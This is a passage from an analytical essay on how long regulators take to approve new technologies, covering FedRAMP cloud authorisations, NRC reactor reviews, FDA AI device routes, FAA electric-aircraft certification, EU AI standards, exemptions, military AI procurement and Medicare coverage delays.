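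FedRAMP limited who could apply to its second pilot and gave certain AI services priority. The pilot opened in November 2025 and produced its first authorisations 108 days later, on 6 March 2026. According to FedRAMP (2026), assessors liked working closely with FedRAMP but were unsure how deeply they had to test. Automated checks are certainly more frequent than the old annual audits, but that uncertainty is a reason to be careful about calling them stricter, because even an hourly check can test the wrong thing.

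FedRAMP had planned to open 20x to everyone by the end of March 2026. According to its *Propelling Change* (2026), it published the final rules in June and scheduled applications to open on 3 August for Class A, the new entry level, and on 31 August for Classes B and C. Classes B and C roughly match the old "low" and "moderate" security levels.

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by 3 November FedRAMP had issued seven full Class A certificates and one full Class C certificate, which went to the AI search company Perplexity. It had issued none in Class B or in Class D, the highest. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government already had pilot certificates. Perplexity got its certificate about nine weeks after the Class C route opened, so its review under the final rules probably took no longer than that. This is encouraging,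 but it is only one company. Nearly 100 other products were still in the process, so their full review times are not yet known. Many have probably not submitted a file yet, so their number doesn't show that a new queue has formed. FedRAMP aims to decide within 30 days of submission, but the number of certificates doesn't show how often it meets that target.

More than 17 months passed between the announcement of the 20x reform in March 2025 and the first Class A certificate. A change of procedure can remove a delay quickly once it takes effect, but an agency first has to write the rules, test them, collect comments and train assessors.

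### Two new reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors in the US, has published planned and actual times for several recent reviews. The best known is the review of Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, a reactor that the company TerraPower will cool with liquid sodium instead of water. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, the technical review took 18 months instead of the planned 27.

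That period runs from when the NRC accepts the application as complete enough to review until staff finish their safety evaluation. The table also includes the stages before and after, using dates from Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) and from NRC (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From announcing the design to filing the application | August 2020 to March 2024 | 43 months |
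| Acceptance check | March to May 2024 | 2 months |
| Technical review | May 2024 to December 2025 | About 18 months |
| Hearing and the Commission's decision | December 2025 to March 2026 | 3 months |
| Construction and operating licence | March 2026 to 2030 (planned) | About 4 years |

The technical review takes up only about 15% of the time between the announcement and the planned completion. The 43 months before filing included years of talks with the NRC, but TerraPower was also designing the reactor and choosing a site, so not all of that time was regulatory delay. The permit allows only construction, and TerraPower still has to apply for an operating licence and get the NRC's approval before it can run the reactor. That review can overlap with construction, so it may not delay the project.

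The project is still behind its original schedule despite the faster review. In 2020 the US Department of Energy wanted the reactor running within seven years. Completion is now expected in 2030, three years after that target.

### The 18-month limit

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to replace its nonbinding schedules with fixed deadlines. The order allows at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, counted from "the first required step in the regulatory process". The limit is one year for an application to continue operating an existing reactor.

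The NRC's interim schedules also allow 18 months, but for a different period. According to the NRC's *NEIMA Milestone Schedules of Requested Activities of the Commission*, that period starts after the acceptance check and ends with the final safety evaluation, before the hearing and the Commission's decision. TerraPower's review roughly met that schedule. If filing the application counts as the first required step, TerraPower waited 24 months for a final decision, six more than the order would allow. The NRC acknowledges the mismatch and expects to change its schedules once it has new rules, including rules for shorter hearings.

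The interim schedules also allow 18 months for a construction permit and another 18 for an operating licence. A company that applies for them separately, as TerraPower is doing, could therefore face 36 months of technical review even if the NRC meets both targets.

### Where the nine months went

NRC (2025) attributes part of TerraPower's faster review to two changes that followed the executive order. Staff streamlined the environmental review, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, did a narrower review than usual. The committee now focuses on what is new or noteworthy in a design.

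Staff hours give a rough idea of whether staff also looked less closely. The review took 33% less time than planned but used only 11% less of the budgeted resources. The NRC therefore did about a third more work per month than planned, and most of the time saved seems to have come from concentrating the work. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the NRC wrote the original estimate, and a generous estimate makes any review look efficient. Hours also don't measure what a fuller committee review might have found, and with so few new reactors, an increase in accident risk could go unnoticed for decades.

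A different kind of saving came when another company, Kairos Power, applied to build two very similar test reactors cooled by molten salt, Hermes 1 and then Hermes 2. The technical review took 18 months for Hermes 1 and 10 months for Hermes 2. The NRC used 60% fewer resources on the second review, partly because it could reuse environmental information from the first.

Time fell by less than work did, and the difference gives a crude estimate of how much of a review doesn't shrink with the work. Suppose each review consists of a part that stays the same, a, and a part that is proportional to the work, b for the first review and 0.4b for the second:

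a + b = 18
a + 0.4b = 10

Subtracting gives b = 13.3 months and a = 4.7. On these assumptions, even a review that needed almost no work would take nearly five months. Two reviews are too few to test the assumptions, and the NRC may have put fewer people on Hermes 2. But some delay that doesn't depend on the amount of work is plausible, since staff have to wait for the applicant's answers, for colleagues and for fixed meeting dates.

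The NRC scrutinized the Hermes 2 application less than the earlier one, but the design probably received no less scrutiny overall, because the NRC had already examined most of it. The risk is that staff could dismiss an important difference between the two reactors as too minor to examine again. Hermes 2 is larger and will generate electricity, for instance, so staff had to decide which of the old conclusions still applied.

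### AI medical devices

The FDA has made many more decisions about AI devices than the NRC has about new reactors. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 devices authorised in 2024 that appear on the agency's public AI list. Review times are in calendar days from submission to clearance, including time the company spends answering questions. The 159 devices that took the 510(k) route had a median of 151 days, and the nine that took the De Novo route had a median of 372. Radiology devices, by far the largest group, had a median of 146 days. Overall, review times ranged from 23 to 887 days.

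Companies that change their own cleared device can sometimes use a shorter form of the first route, called a Special 510(k). It accounted for 20 of the 159 clearances in 2024, but the study gives no separate median for it. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives a median of 29 days from receipt to decision for 12 Special 510(k)s, compared with 170.5 days for traditional 510(k)s, calculated from FDA records.

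| What the FDA can compare the device with | Route | Median days to decision | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier device of its kind | De Novo | 372 | 2024 |
| A similar device already on sale | 510(k), all forms | 151 | 2024 |
| A similar device already on sale | Traditional 510(k) | 170.5 | April to June 2026 |
| The company's own earlier version | Special 510(k) | 29 | April to June 2026 |

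Moving a file from one route to another would not necessarily change its review time by the difference between these figures. A product with no predecessor is likely to raise harder questions on any route, and the files eligible for the shortest route are the easiest ones. The FDA also aims to decide Special 510(k)s within 30 days, which probably helps explain the median of 29, much as other FDA decisions cluster before their deadlines.

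Some changes that went through the short route look minor, such as Aidoc moving a program for head scans to a different cloud environment. Others could affect patients more directly. Lunit changed the model and the outputs of its breast-cancer software, and Imeka extended its brain-scan analysis to adolescents. A month may well be enough to check such a change if the company has run a good comparison with the old version, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it has. In 2024 only 29% of the public summaries reported both sensitivity (the share of real cases a device catches) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), though the FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain.

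There is no clear sign that disclosure got worse as reviews got faster. The 2024 study reports shorter review times than for earlier AI devices, while the share of summaries that gave patients' race or ethnicity rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. That share is still low, and disclosure is only a rough measure of scrutiny.

### Approving changes in advance

Even a short review is a problem for software that changes often. Suppose a company has an improved model ready every six months. If each version needed a 151-day review, it would reach hospitals only a month before the next one was ready. With a 29-day review, hospitals would get each version about a month late.

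A predetermined change control plan removes the wait for review of changes the company can foresee. In its application, the company describes which parts of the algorithm it intends to change, how it will test each new version and what results it must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release versions that stay within the plan without a new application. It still has to run the tests, so it saves only the review time. For the invented lung program, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided the retrained program caught at least as many cancers as before in a fixed set of test cases.

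The plan moves the FDA's review earlier. Reviewers judge the test before anyone knows the results, which makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering test afterwards. But the company runs the test itself, and the FDA doesn't review the new version before it reaches patients, so a plan with a weak test could let through a long series of poor updates. The 2024 study could not examine devices after authorisation, so it doesn't show how well companies follow their plans.

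Few companies use these plans so far. They appeared in 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024, or 17%, and in 12 of 86 authorisations from the second quarter of 2026, or 14%, by Innolitics' count. The study's explanation is that manufacturers are unsure what the FDA expects. That seems likely for 2024, when the guidance was new, but less so for 2026. Plans may also be hard to write for models whose next improvement nobody can predict. A plan also doesn't avoid the first full review. Eleven of the 12 plans from 2026 were authorised through traditional 510(k)s, and the other was for a device whose plan the FDA had already cleared that way.

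FedRAMP has made a similar change for cloud services. In 2023 a software trade association complained that approval for a significant change to an authorised service took 4 to 12 months. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a procedure that lets companies notify agencies of such changes instead of seeking approval first. This goes further than the FDA's plans, because companies do not need approval for a list of future changes. It is also easier to restore a cloud service to its previous version than to treat a missed cancer. The FAA is stricter than both and wants separate safety assurance for each updated version of a learned system.

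### Why repeats are fast

Precedent explains both the reactor and the device figures. The first product of its kind raises unanswered questions, such as what could go wrong, which tests would reveal it and what result is good enough. Once the agency answers them, later applicants can use the answers. A De Novo decision makes this formal by creating a category of device and stating what evidence later applicants must provide, and they can then use the 510(k) route. In spring 2026, for example, the FDA created a category for software that distinguishes Parkinson's disease from similar conditions on brain scans.

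Agencies also rely on each other's precedents. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 350 new decisions to reuse an existing FedRAMP authorisation, compared with 131 new authorisations on the old route. Each reuse saves an agency from repeating a security assessment, but it also spreads any mistake in the original. Doubts about a widely used Microsoft product therefore matter far beyond the first agency to approve it. Reuse has become harder to track because FedRAMP stopped publishing the figures in July 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

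Errors can build up along a chain of precedents, too. For the AI devices of 2024, the earlier device cited for comparison had a median age of 2.2 years, so a chain of five comparisons would cover about 11 years. If each device in a hypothetical chain caught 2% fewer cancers than the one before, a difference small enough to pass as equivalent, the device at the end of five comparisons would catch nearly 10% fewer than the original. Comparing every device with the original as well would reveal this decline, but would add work to each review.

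Waiting for a precedent shortens the second review but can delay its result. Suppose two companies have similar reactors ready on the same day. If both file at once and the NRC has enough staff, both reviews end after 18 months. If the second company waits for the first review to finish, its own review takes 10 months, so it gets its answer after 28 months, 10 months later than if it had filed at once. Waiting reduces the NRC's total work by 30%, because the second review needs 60% less work. Scherer's research teams faced the same trade-off between time and total work.

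A company with money can still reduce the delay by creating a precedent early. While developing the product it wants to sell, it can seek approval for a small or low-risk version, as Collins did with its cruising-altitude component, so that the approval has time to become useful before the company needs it. This works only if the later product resembles the earlier one. If AI methods changed completely every two years, new products would continue to lack precedents, however many earlier ones the agency had approved.

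FedRAMP's five weeks came from reassigning staff and narrowing the review, not from precedent. Precedent does not explain TerraPower's 18 months either, since the NRC had not approved a commercial reactor cooled by anything but water for over 40 years. Agencies can also speed up a first review, but with no earlier answers to reuse, they have to drop work or do it faster.

### AI on both sides of the desk

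AI could reduce the staff work in first reviews by doing some of the reading and writing. The NRC has tested its internal AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its licensing staff use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents. The NRC gives no figure for the hours or months these tools save. It also doesn't mention them when it explains TerraPower's faster review, so the recent improvement in reactor reviews is not evidence that AI assistance speeds them up.

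The Hermes estimate suggests that if AI halved the work in an 18-month review and nothing else changed, the review would take roughly 11 months. If AI cut the work to a tenth, the review would take roughly six months, including the 4.7 months that did not shrink between the two Hermes reviews. Shortening that part would require quicker answers from applicants or fewer fixed meetings, and AI could at least help with the answers.

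For applicants, FedRAMP already publishes its 2026 rules in a format meant for AI agents. In its second 20x pilot, reviews went faster when companies submitted evidence in a consistent, machine-readable form and stated clearly what would count as a failed check. FedRAMP did not measure how much faster they went. Software can also produce evidence in this form without AI.

But making applications easier to write can also lengthen the queue, by increasing both the number of applications and the share that are weak. AI will make it easier to write an application that looks complete, even for a product that is nowhere near ready, and weak applications already took up a lot of FedRAMP's time in the first 20x pilot. Limiting who may apply, as FedRAMP did for its second pilot, is one defence, though it also keeps out good products from companies the agency doesn't know.

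Agencies could test fairly cheaply whether AI lets them review faster without missing more flaws. An agency could take old applications whose flaws it already knows, give them to some reviewers with the AI tool and to others without it, and record the hours spent and the flaws found. The number of flaws found matters more than the hours, because reviewers might finish in half the time by trusting a summary instead of reading the file.

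## Where permission is required, and how it is avoided or waived

A faster review helps only products that need review. Companies can sell much software without anyone's permission, while some products need permission but no agency has yet written detailed rules for granting it.

The default rule determines whether people may use a product before any authority has made a decision about it. Most software is permitted by default, so people may use it until an authority forbids it. New drugs and airliners are forbidden by default, so nobody may use them until an authority allows it.

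Whether a product is permitted or forbidden by default matters most when there is no standard, meaning a technical document that sets out what the product must do and how to test it. Without a standard, an authority can't easily approve a product that is forbidden by default, while a product that is permitted by default stays on sale and doesn't have to be tested against anything. A one-year delay in writing a standard can therefore keep a forbidden product off the market for a year, or leave the public unprotected from a permitted one for that time.

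Which delay does more harm depends on the odds. Suppose a product saves ten lives a month if it works and costs 50 a month if it has a hidden fault. With a 10% chance of a fault, each month of waiting gives up nine lives on average and avoids five deaths, so waiting does harm. With a 20% chance, it gives up eight lives and avoids ten deaths. (This assumes that nobody would notice the deaths and withdraw the product, which makes waiting look better than it is.)

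Whether a product needs permission by default also affects who wants the rules written quickly. An aircraft maker that can't sell anything until the rules exist has a strong reason to help write them, while a company that is already selling its product loses nothing if they come late, and may gain.

### Electric aircraft without a standard

Electric air taxis are forbidden by default. Most are eVTOLs, which take off and land vertically like a helicopter but fly forward on wings. GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026) reports that the FAA had received 23 certification projects with electric propulsion since 2018, out of 16,788 projects of all kinds. By March 2026, the FAA had not certified any crewed electric aircraft.

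The FAA has standards for aeroplanes and for helicopters, but none for eVTOLs, which are partly both. It therefore assembles requirements for each eVTOL from the existing rules. For electric engines, it adds special conditions to the ordinary engine standard. Safran, for example, had to protect its engine's high-voltage wiring against discharges that could start a fire. By March 2026 the FAA had issued tailored requirements for four electric engines and for two eVTOLs, made by Joby and Archer. Most of the other projects did not yet have theirs.

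According to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), agreeing on these requirements is the slow part of the process because the company and the FAA go back and forth over proposed criteria and large amounts of reliability data. The FAA also surprised the industry in 2022 by moving eVTOLs from the small-aeroplane standards to the case-by-case route.

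Certifying a new type of aircraft may take five to nine years, apparently counted from the application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026). That period includes much of the company's own design and testing. GAO found that some start-ups also apply before they are ready because they want an early certification document to show investors. A long interval between application and certificate is therefore weak evidence that the FAA is slow.

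Shared standards would spare later applicants much of the negotiation. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to update its engine and propeller standards for electric propulsion, and the FAA planned to give the task to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee. But the trade publication AIN (2026) reports that the committee lost its members in August 2025, when the government set out to dissolve and re-form its advisory committees. Nominations for new members closed on 20 October. Seven months later the transport secretary had still not appointed anyone, so the committee could not accept tasks. The charter the FAA (2025) published for the committee was due to expire on 14 September 2026 unless renewed.

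Appointing a committee costs very little, so lack of money can't explain this wait. The empty committee probably didn't delay Joby or Archer, since both already had their own requirements. It is more likely to delay companies that apply later, which will have to negotiate case by case for longer.

The effect of staff shortages is harder to judge. In July 2025 two FAA branches were short of eight people with experience in electric propulsion, and four of the seven manufacturers that GAO interviewed said the agency had too few experts. The FAA said in March 2026 that shortages were not slowing these projects. But applicants do have to wait for FAA staff more than usual. For conventional aircraft, the FAA lets approved engineers, some on the manufacturer's payroll, do certain checks on its behalf. It doesn't yet allow this for electric propulsion because it has too little experience with the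 technology. An established manufacturer of conventional aircraft can therefore pay for some certification work that an air taxi company must leave to the FAA.

Air taxi launch dates have slipped repeatedly. Uber's division first expected to start service in 2023. Joby, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later named 2025 and 2026. By December 2026 no eVTOL had a type certificate and nobody had bought a ticket for a flight in one, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026).

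Joby and Archer now expect their first commercial passenger flights in the US in 2027, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026). Part of the delay is technical. As of November 2026, Archer had not completed a piloted flight that changes from hovering to flying on the wings, which Joby had done in April 2025. Joby was still testing its own aircraft and expected FAA pilots to begin training on them in the first half of 2027. Joby says the certification flights that follow typically take 6 to 18 months, so if they begin in mid-2027, they would end between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Joby plans to fly several aircraft at once, so money can shorten this step.

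A bill in Congress would require the FAA to publish expected times for the main steps of certification. In July 2026 a Senate committee amended it to make those times non-binding, according to Inman and colleagues. The published times would help companies plan, but the FAA would face no penalty for missing them. The deadlines in the drug-fee law had more force because Congress could refuse to renew the fees.

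### The European AI standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Companies must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human control. Until these requirements take effect, the Act permits high-risk systems by default. After that, a company must show that its system complies before selling it, although in many cases it can do the assessment itself.

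The Act describes the duties in general terms. European standards, which were due in August 2025, are supposed to turn them into procedures that a company can follow. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, has worked on AI since 2021, with members from industry, universities and campaign groups.

These are consensus standards, meaning that their drafters try to settle objections instead of simply outvoting the objectors. A working group of experts writes a draft, which then goes to Enquiry, a public consultation in which national standards bodies comment and give their verdict. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies normally hold a Formal Vote on it. After publication, the European Commission still has to accept the standard for use under the Act.

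More money could pay for more expert time, and AI could draft the text and sort the comments, but neither would shorten the consultation period. People may also continue to disagree about how much bias is acceptable, even if the drafting is faster.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the process. They asked that a small group of experts already active on the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the Enquiry went well, the organisations would skip the Formal Vote, and comments made during the Enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard.

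Members outside the small group have good reason to object to this. One of them could find a mistake, report it during the Enquiry and still see the mistaken text become the standard. Companies would have built their testing around that text by the time a corrected version was published. A small group also gives its members more influence over the draft, and a large company can spare an expert more easily than a charity can. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and point out that the Enquiry stays open to everyone.

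The shortcuts have not saved much time so far. They were meant to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, but none had been published by 10 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The first one expected, on quality management, had gone through a formal vote, so it apparently didn't use the shortcut. Four drafts were in public consultation, and two more, on bias and on data quality, were not due to enter it until September.

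That July, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, partly so that companies would have the standards before they had to comply. The duties for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into other products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The late standards therefore didn't stop companies from selling, but job applicants rejected by a faulty program will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

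The postponement doesn't help a product that another law forbids without prior approval. A diagnostic program still needs a certificate under the EU's medical device rules, whatever happens to the AI Act.

### Exemptions and supervised pilots

A company whose product is forbidden by default can try to avoid the slow process of getting permission. The most cautious way is to seek an exemption that allows limited use under supervision.

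In June 2025 an executive order created a programme in which states and companies fly real missions with electric and other new aircraft that do not yet have type certificates. The government chose eight projects in March 2026, and the first mission took place in July, 13 months after the order. Two electric aeroplanes made by Beta carried a genetically modified pig heart in relay from Virginia to Baltimore. In August an uncrewed cargo aircraft flew in Louisiana.

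For air taxis, the time saved is modest. Joby says the programme will let it carry paying passengers only after FAA test pilots have started flying its aircraft for certification. Those tests typically take 6 to 18 months, so the exemption can bring Joby's first revenue forward by at most about that long. During that time, passengers would fly in an aircraft that the FAA had not finished testing.

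The flights also produce evidence that the FAA plans to use in writing its rules. But the programme can't easily grow into a normal air service. A manufacturer generally needs a type certificate before it can get approval for mass production, and somebody has to supervise every project.

A market survey certificate is a narrower exemption that lets a manufacturer demonstrate an aircraft to prospective customers. In October 2026 Beta received the first one for an eVTOL, according to General Aviation News' *BETA Technologies Earns Landmark FAA Airworthiness Certification* (2026). Archer plans to fly passengers under such a certificate, but the one it received in November covers only runway take-offs and landings. Archer has to complete the piloted change from hovering to winged flight and log 50 hours of flight testing before it can request permission for vertical take-offs with passengers.

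States can run similar pilots in medicine. Utah announced one in January 2026 for AI that renews prescriptions. Suppose doctors in such a pilot check the first 250 renewals and find no dangerous mistakes. By the 3/p rule, this shows with 95% confidence that the program makes such mistakes in fewer than 1.2% of cases. If the state then allowed a million renewals a year, the evidence would still be consistent with up to 12,000 dangerous mistakes a year. A small pilot can expose a bad product quickly, but it provides little evidence about rare harms. To learn about those, the state would have to keep checking a sample of renewals as the number of renewals grew.

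### Emergency powers

Emergency powers go further by letting the authority accept less evidence before general use. The FDA, for example, cut about four months from the safety follow-up for the Covid-19 vaccines. Very few products will qualify, because an ordinary disease or a slow hospital doesn't count as an emergency.

War is a more common emergency. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft, and it has since done so in as little as two weeks, according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. This compares an old average with a new best case, so the typical saving must be smaller, though it is probably still large.

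The Ukrainian method works because little is lost when a drone fails. Most of the small drones cost less than $1,000, and a human pilot usually steers them. A soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." In effect, the army tests its systems at the front instead of in the laboratory, and it collects evidence quickly there. That would be a terrible way to test an airliner, and a poor way to test a cancer program whose mistakes take years to appear.

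### Launching in another country

A company can also start in a country that approves its product sooner. China's aviation authority has certified two electric aircraft that take off vertically, one from EHang and one from AutoFlight, for design, production and delivery. This doesn't prove that China requires less evidence, since EHang's aircraft, for instance, has no wings and never has to make the difficult change from hovering to winged flight.

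Approval in China has not opened the American market to these aircraft, because the FAA still allows them only experimental use and limited demonstrations. International agreements generally let the FAA recognise foreign certificates, but it can ask for more tests first. In 2025 the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint plan to make it easier to recognise each other's certificates. Until regulators recognise each other's decisions, launching in another country saves time only for customers there.

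Testing or operating abroad can still save time at home. If an air taxi flies thousands of passengers abroad, its maker learns which parts fail and can bring the record to the FAA. Companies can likewise use results from early drug trials in Australia to support applications elsewhere. The value of this evidence depends on how closely the foreign conditions match those at home and how openly the company reports accidents. If the foreign authority has asked for less proof, that country's citizens bear the extra risk.

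### Leaving the decision to a human

Some products avoid needing permission by advising a person instead of acting. Under a 2016 US law, certain software that gives doctors recommendations doesn't count as a medical device, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for each one. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exception, so the invented lung program would still need clearance. If it could, the company would skip the four months of preparing an application and the five months of FDA review. It might also be tempted to skip most of the 34 months it spent on evidence, which would save far more time but be much riskier.

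The exception relies on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. This works best when the software recommends something odd and the doctor has time to think about it, but poorly when the software misses something. Doctors made all the decisions when hospitals used Epic's sepsis program, but they had no warning to respond to when the program missed a case.

Human checking also limits how much work the AI can take over. If a doctor needs two minutes to check each recommendation, they can check at most 30 an hour, however fast the software is. The company gets its product into use early but loses much of the speed that made it attractive.

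In aviation, keeping a human in the cockpit can help produce the missing evidence. In 2026 Joby flew an automated Cessna across the US and back with a safety pilot on board. The company says the pilot did not touch the controls on the eastbound crossing. A long record of such flights would show how often the pilot has to intervene, which the FAA would want to know before allowing flights without one. However, one crossing is a very short record, and airlines save no wages while the pilot still has to be on board.

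### Use without approval

Staff can also start using AI without asking their employer. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with managers at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy or water services. Managers at 26 of them described unapproved use as widespread, and one put it at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The other organisation had blocked unapproved AI tools early. Employees were using public chatbots for everyday work, and one participant admitted to preparing a technical report that way.

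This route avoids nearly all the waiting, because an employee can open a chatbot in a minute. It has also spread further than any official exemption. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no sign of staff using unapproved AI for safety-critical tasks or letting it act on its own. That makes sense, since an employee can paste a report into a chatbot but can't connect the chatbot to a power station's controls without others noticing. The managers may not know everything their staff do, so the study could have missed some riskier use.

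The organisations reported no major incidents, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds because nobody keeps proper records of unapproved use. A manager investigating a mistake may not learn that AI contributed to it, and confidential data can leave the organisation without a trace. An employer would learn more about the risks from a supervised pilot with a hundred users than from thousands of people using the same tool in secret. Secret use does show which tasks people want help with, and an employer could start its approved trials with those tasks.

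Counts of official approvals therefore understate how much people in regulated industries use AI, especially for writing and analysis. The counts are probably much more accurate for AI that controls equipment.

### Urgency and money in the US military

The US military is a good test of what urgency and money can do together, because it approves most of its own equipment, had about $1 trillion in appropriations for 2026 and was at war with Iran that year. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examines eight barriers to the military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as the main example.

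In the Iran war, the US military's Maven system used AI to help staff find and process targets much faster. According to an official whom Steckler cites, image-recognition software raised the system's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. During the first 38 days of the war, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Something else, such as aircraft, weapons, commanders' approval or the supply of worthwhile targets, must therefore have limited the number of strikes.

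Maven had been in development since 2017, so its speed doesn't show how fast a military can adopt AI under pressure. In Steckler's judgement, faster strikes did not bring strategic success. One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed over 175 children and teachers. The military opened a formal investigation, and it is not clear whether AI contributed to the mistake.

LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, is the war's best example of fast procurement. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The war began in February 2026, months after the contract, so it can't be the reason the purchase started quickly. The contract came through a programme for buying new technology that had been in place since 2022. SpektreWorks had also copied an Iranian drone that was already in wide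 use, which presumably removed much of the design work.

Replicator, an earlier attempt that received far more attention, did worse. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Officials involved told Steckler that the programme had to use the armed services' existing contracts and selection committees. Many of the drones were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine.

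Even when the military buys quickly, testing can take most of the time. In 2011 the Navy received an urgent request for what became the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. It awarded a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft first flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, so awarding the contract instantly would have saved about one year out of eight.

In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74%. The cut would shorten testing if the remaining staff ran fewer tests, but it would lengthen the queue if the law still required the same tests.

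Steckler expects a total war with an equally strong enemy to remove more barriers than the Iran war did, so the right-hand column of the table is a forecast. The middle column gives recent examples of each barrier.

| Barrier | Recent experience | Steckler's forecast for total war |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
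| Bureaucracy | Replicator delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands | Faster decisions |
| Culture | Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small, cheap drones | Resistance early on, then acceptance |
| Technology | Drones in Ukraine still need human pilots | More progress, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Testing | Ukraine has approved systems in as little as two weeks | Faster, with a minimum level of safety |
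| Industry | Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them | Higher output, but some parts remain unavailable |
| Integration | Ukraine received its first F-16s 15 months after the US agreed to send them | Still slow and complicated |
| Human oversight | Pilots have waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire | Still a limit on the number of missions |

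The barriers that Steckler expects to fall first are mostly rules and habits, which leaders can decide to change. Parts that no domestic manufacturer can make require new factories, which take years to build. Training also takes time. The US Army trains operators of its larger drones for at least a year, while Ukrainian pilots of small drones need about three months to become minimally effective. More schools could train more people at once, but they would not shorten the training each person needs.

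According to pilots' accounts, permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and could take an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Stricter rules about when to shoot probably explain most of this difference. Commanders could shorten the wait by relaxing the rules, but that would raise the risk of killing civilians. AI might also shorten it by checking targets faster, but some of the wait will remain as long as a person has to take responsibility for each strike.

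Urgency can also make people less willing to try something new. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, a warship's captain had the chance to install an AI-based software update. According to a defence official whom Steckler interviewed, the captain put it off, unsure how the system would behave in combat.

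## After approval: payment, purchasing and use

FDA clearance lets a company sell a device in the US, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. For many devices, the most important payer is Medicare, the federal insurance program for about 68 million mostly older Americans, because private insurers often decide after it does. The invented lung program spent 17 of its 60 months on steps after clearance, eight of them on payment. A real product that needs new Medicare coverage can wait much longer.

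### How long Medicare takes

In *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Sexton, Perl and colleagues (2023) followed 281 technologies that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019, nearly all through premarket approval or De Novo. Medicare doesn't pay directly for 110 of them, such as surgical supplies, and 107 could use existing codes and coverage. The other 64 were novel and needed new coverage. By the end of 2022, 28 of those had at least "nominal" coverage, which usually meant a national decision, favourable decisions from at least three of Medicare's seven regional contractors, or a new product-specific billing code.

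Sexton and colleagues estimate that half of such products reach nominal coverage within 5.7 years of FDA authorisation. This estimate covers all 64 products, including the 36 that were still waiting when the study ended. Eighteen of the 28 successful products got coverage within three years, so the median wait among those 28 must be under three years. The 5.7-year estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval that starts at 4.4 years and has no upper end because too few products had succeeded to calculate one.

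Another study found a median of only 17 months from FDA approval to a national coverage decision. This is compatible with the 5.7-year figure because it covers only products that received a national decision. Those products are a small and probably favoured group, since the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started only three or four national reviews a year between 2018 and 2021. A company still planning its product can't know whether it will be in that group, so 5.7 years is the safer guide for a novel device.

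CMS's official time limit for a national analysis is shorter still, at 9 months, or 12 if outside experts review the evidence. According to GAO's *National Coverage Determinations Are Generally Timely, but Improvements Are Needed* (2025), the agency met that limit in 44 of the 53 analyses it finished between October 2012 and February 2025.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases counted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
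| CMS opens its analysis | Final national decision | 53 finished analyses | About 2 to 20 months |
| FDA approval | National decision | Only products with a decision | Median 17 months |
| FDA authorisation | At least nominal coverage of any kind | All 64 novel products, decided or not | Estimated median 5.7 years |

The official clock does not count time spent on the waiting list. CMS received about seven requests a year up to 2020 and about 12 a year from 2021, but it finished only about four analyses a year over the whole period. The backlog did not grow by the full difference because CMS turned down some requests as incomplete, but it still has too few reviewers for the queue. CMS has had a hiring freeze since July 2023, and the group that does this work lost 22% of its staff after December 2024. McDermott+'s *RAPID pathway speeds coverage but raises evidentiary stakes* explains that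 CMS also normally requires FDA authorisation before it begins a national review, so the two steps usually happen one after the other.

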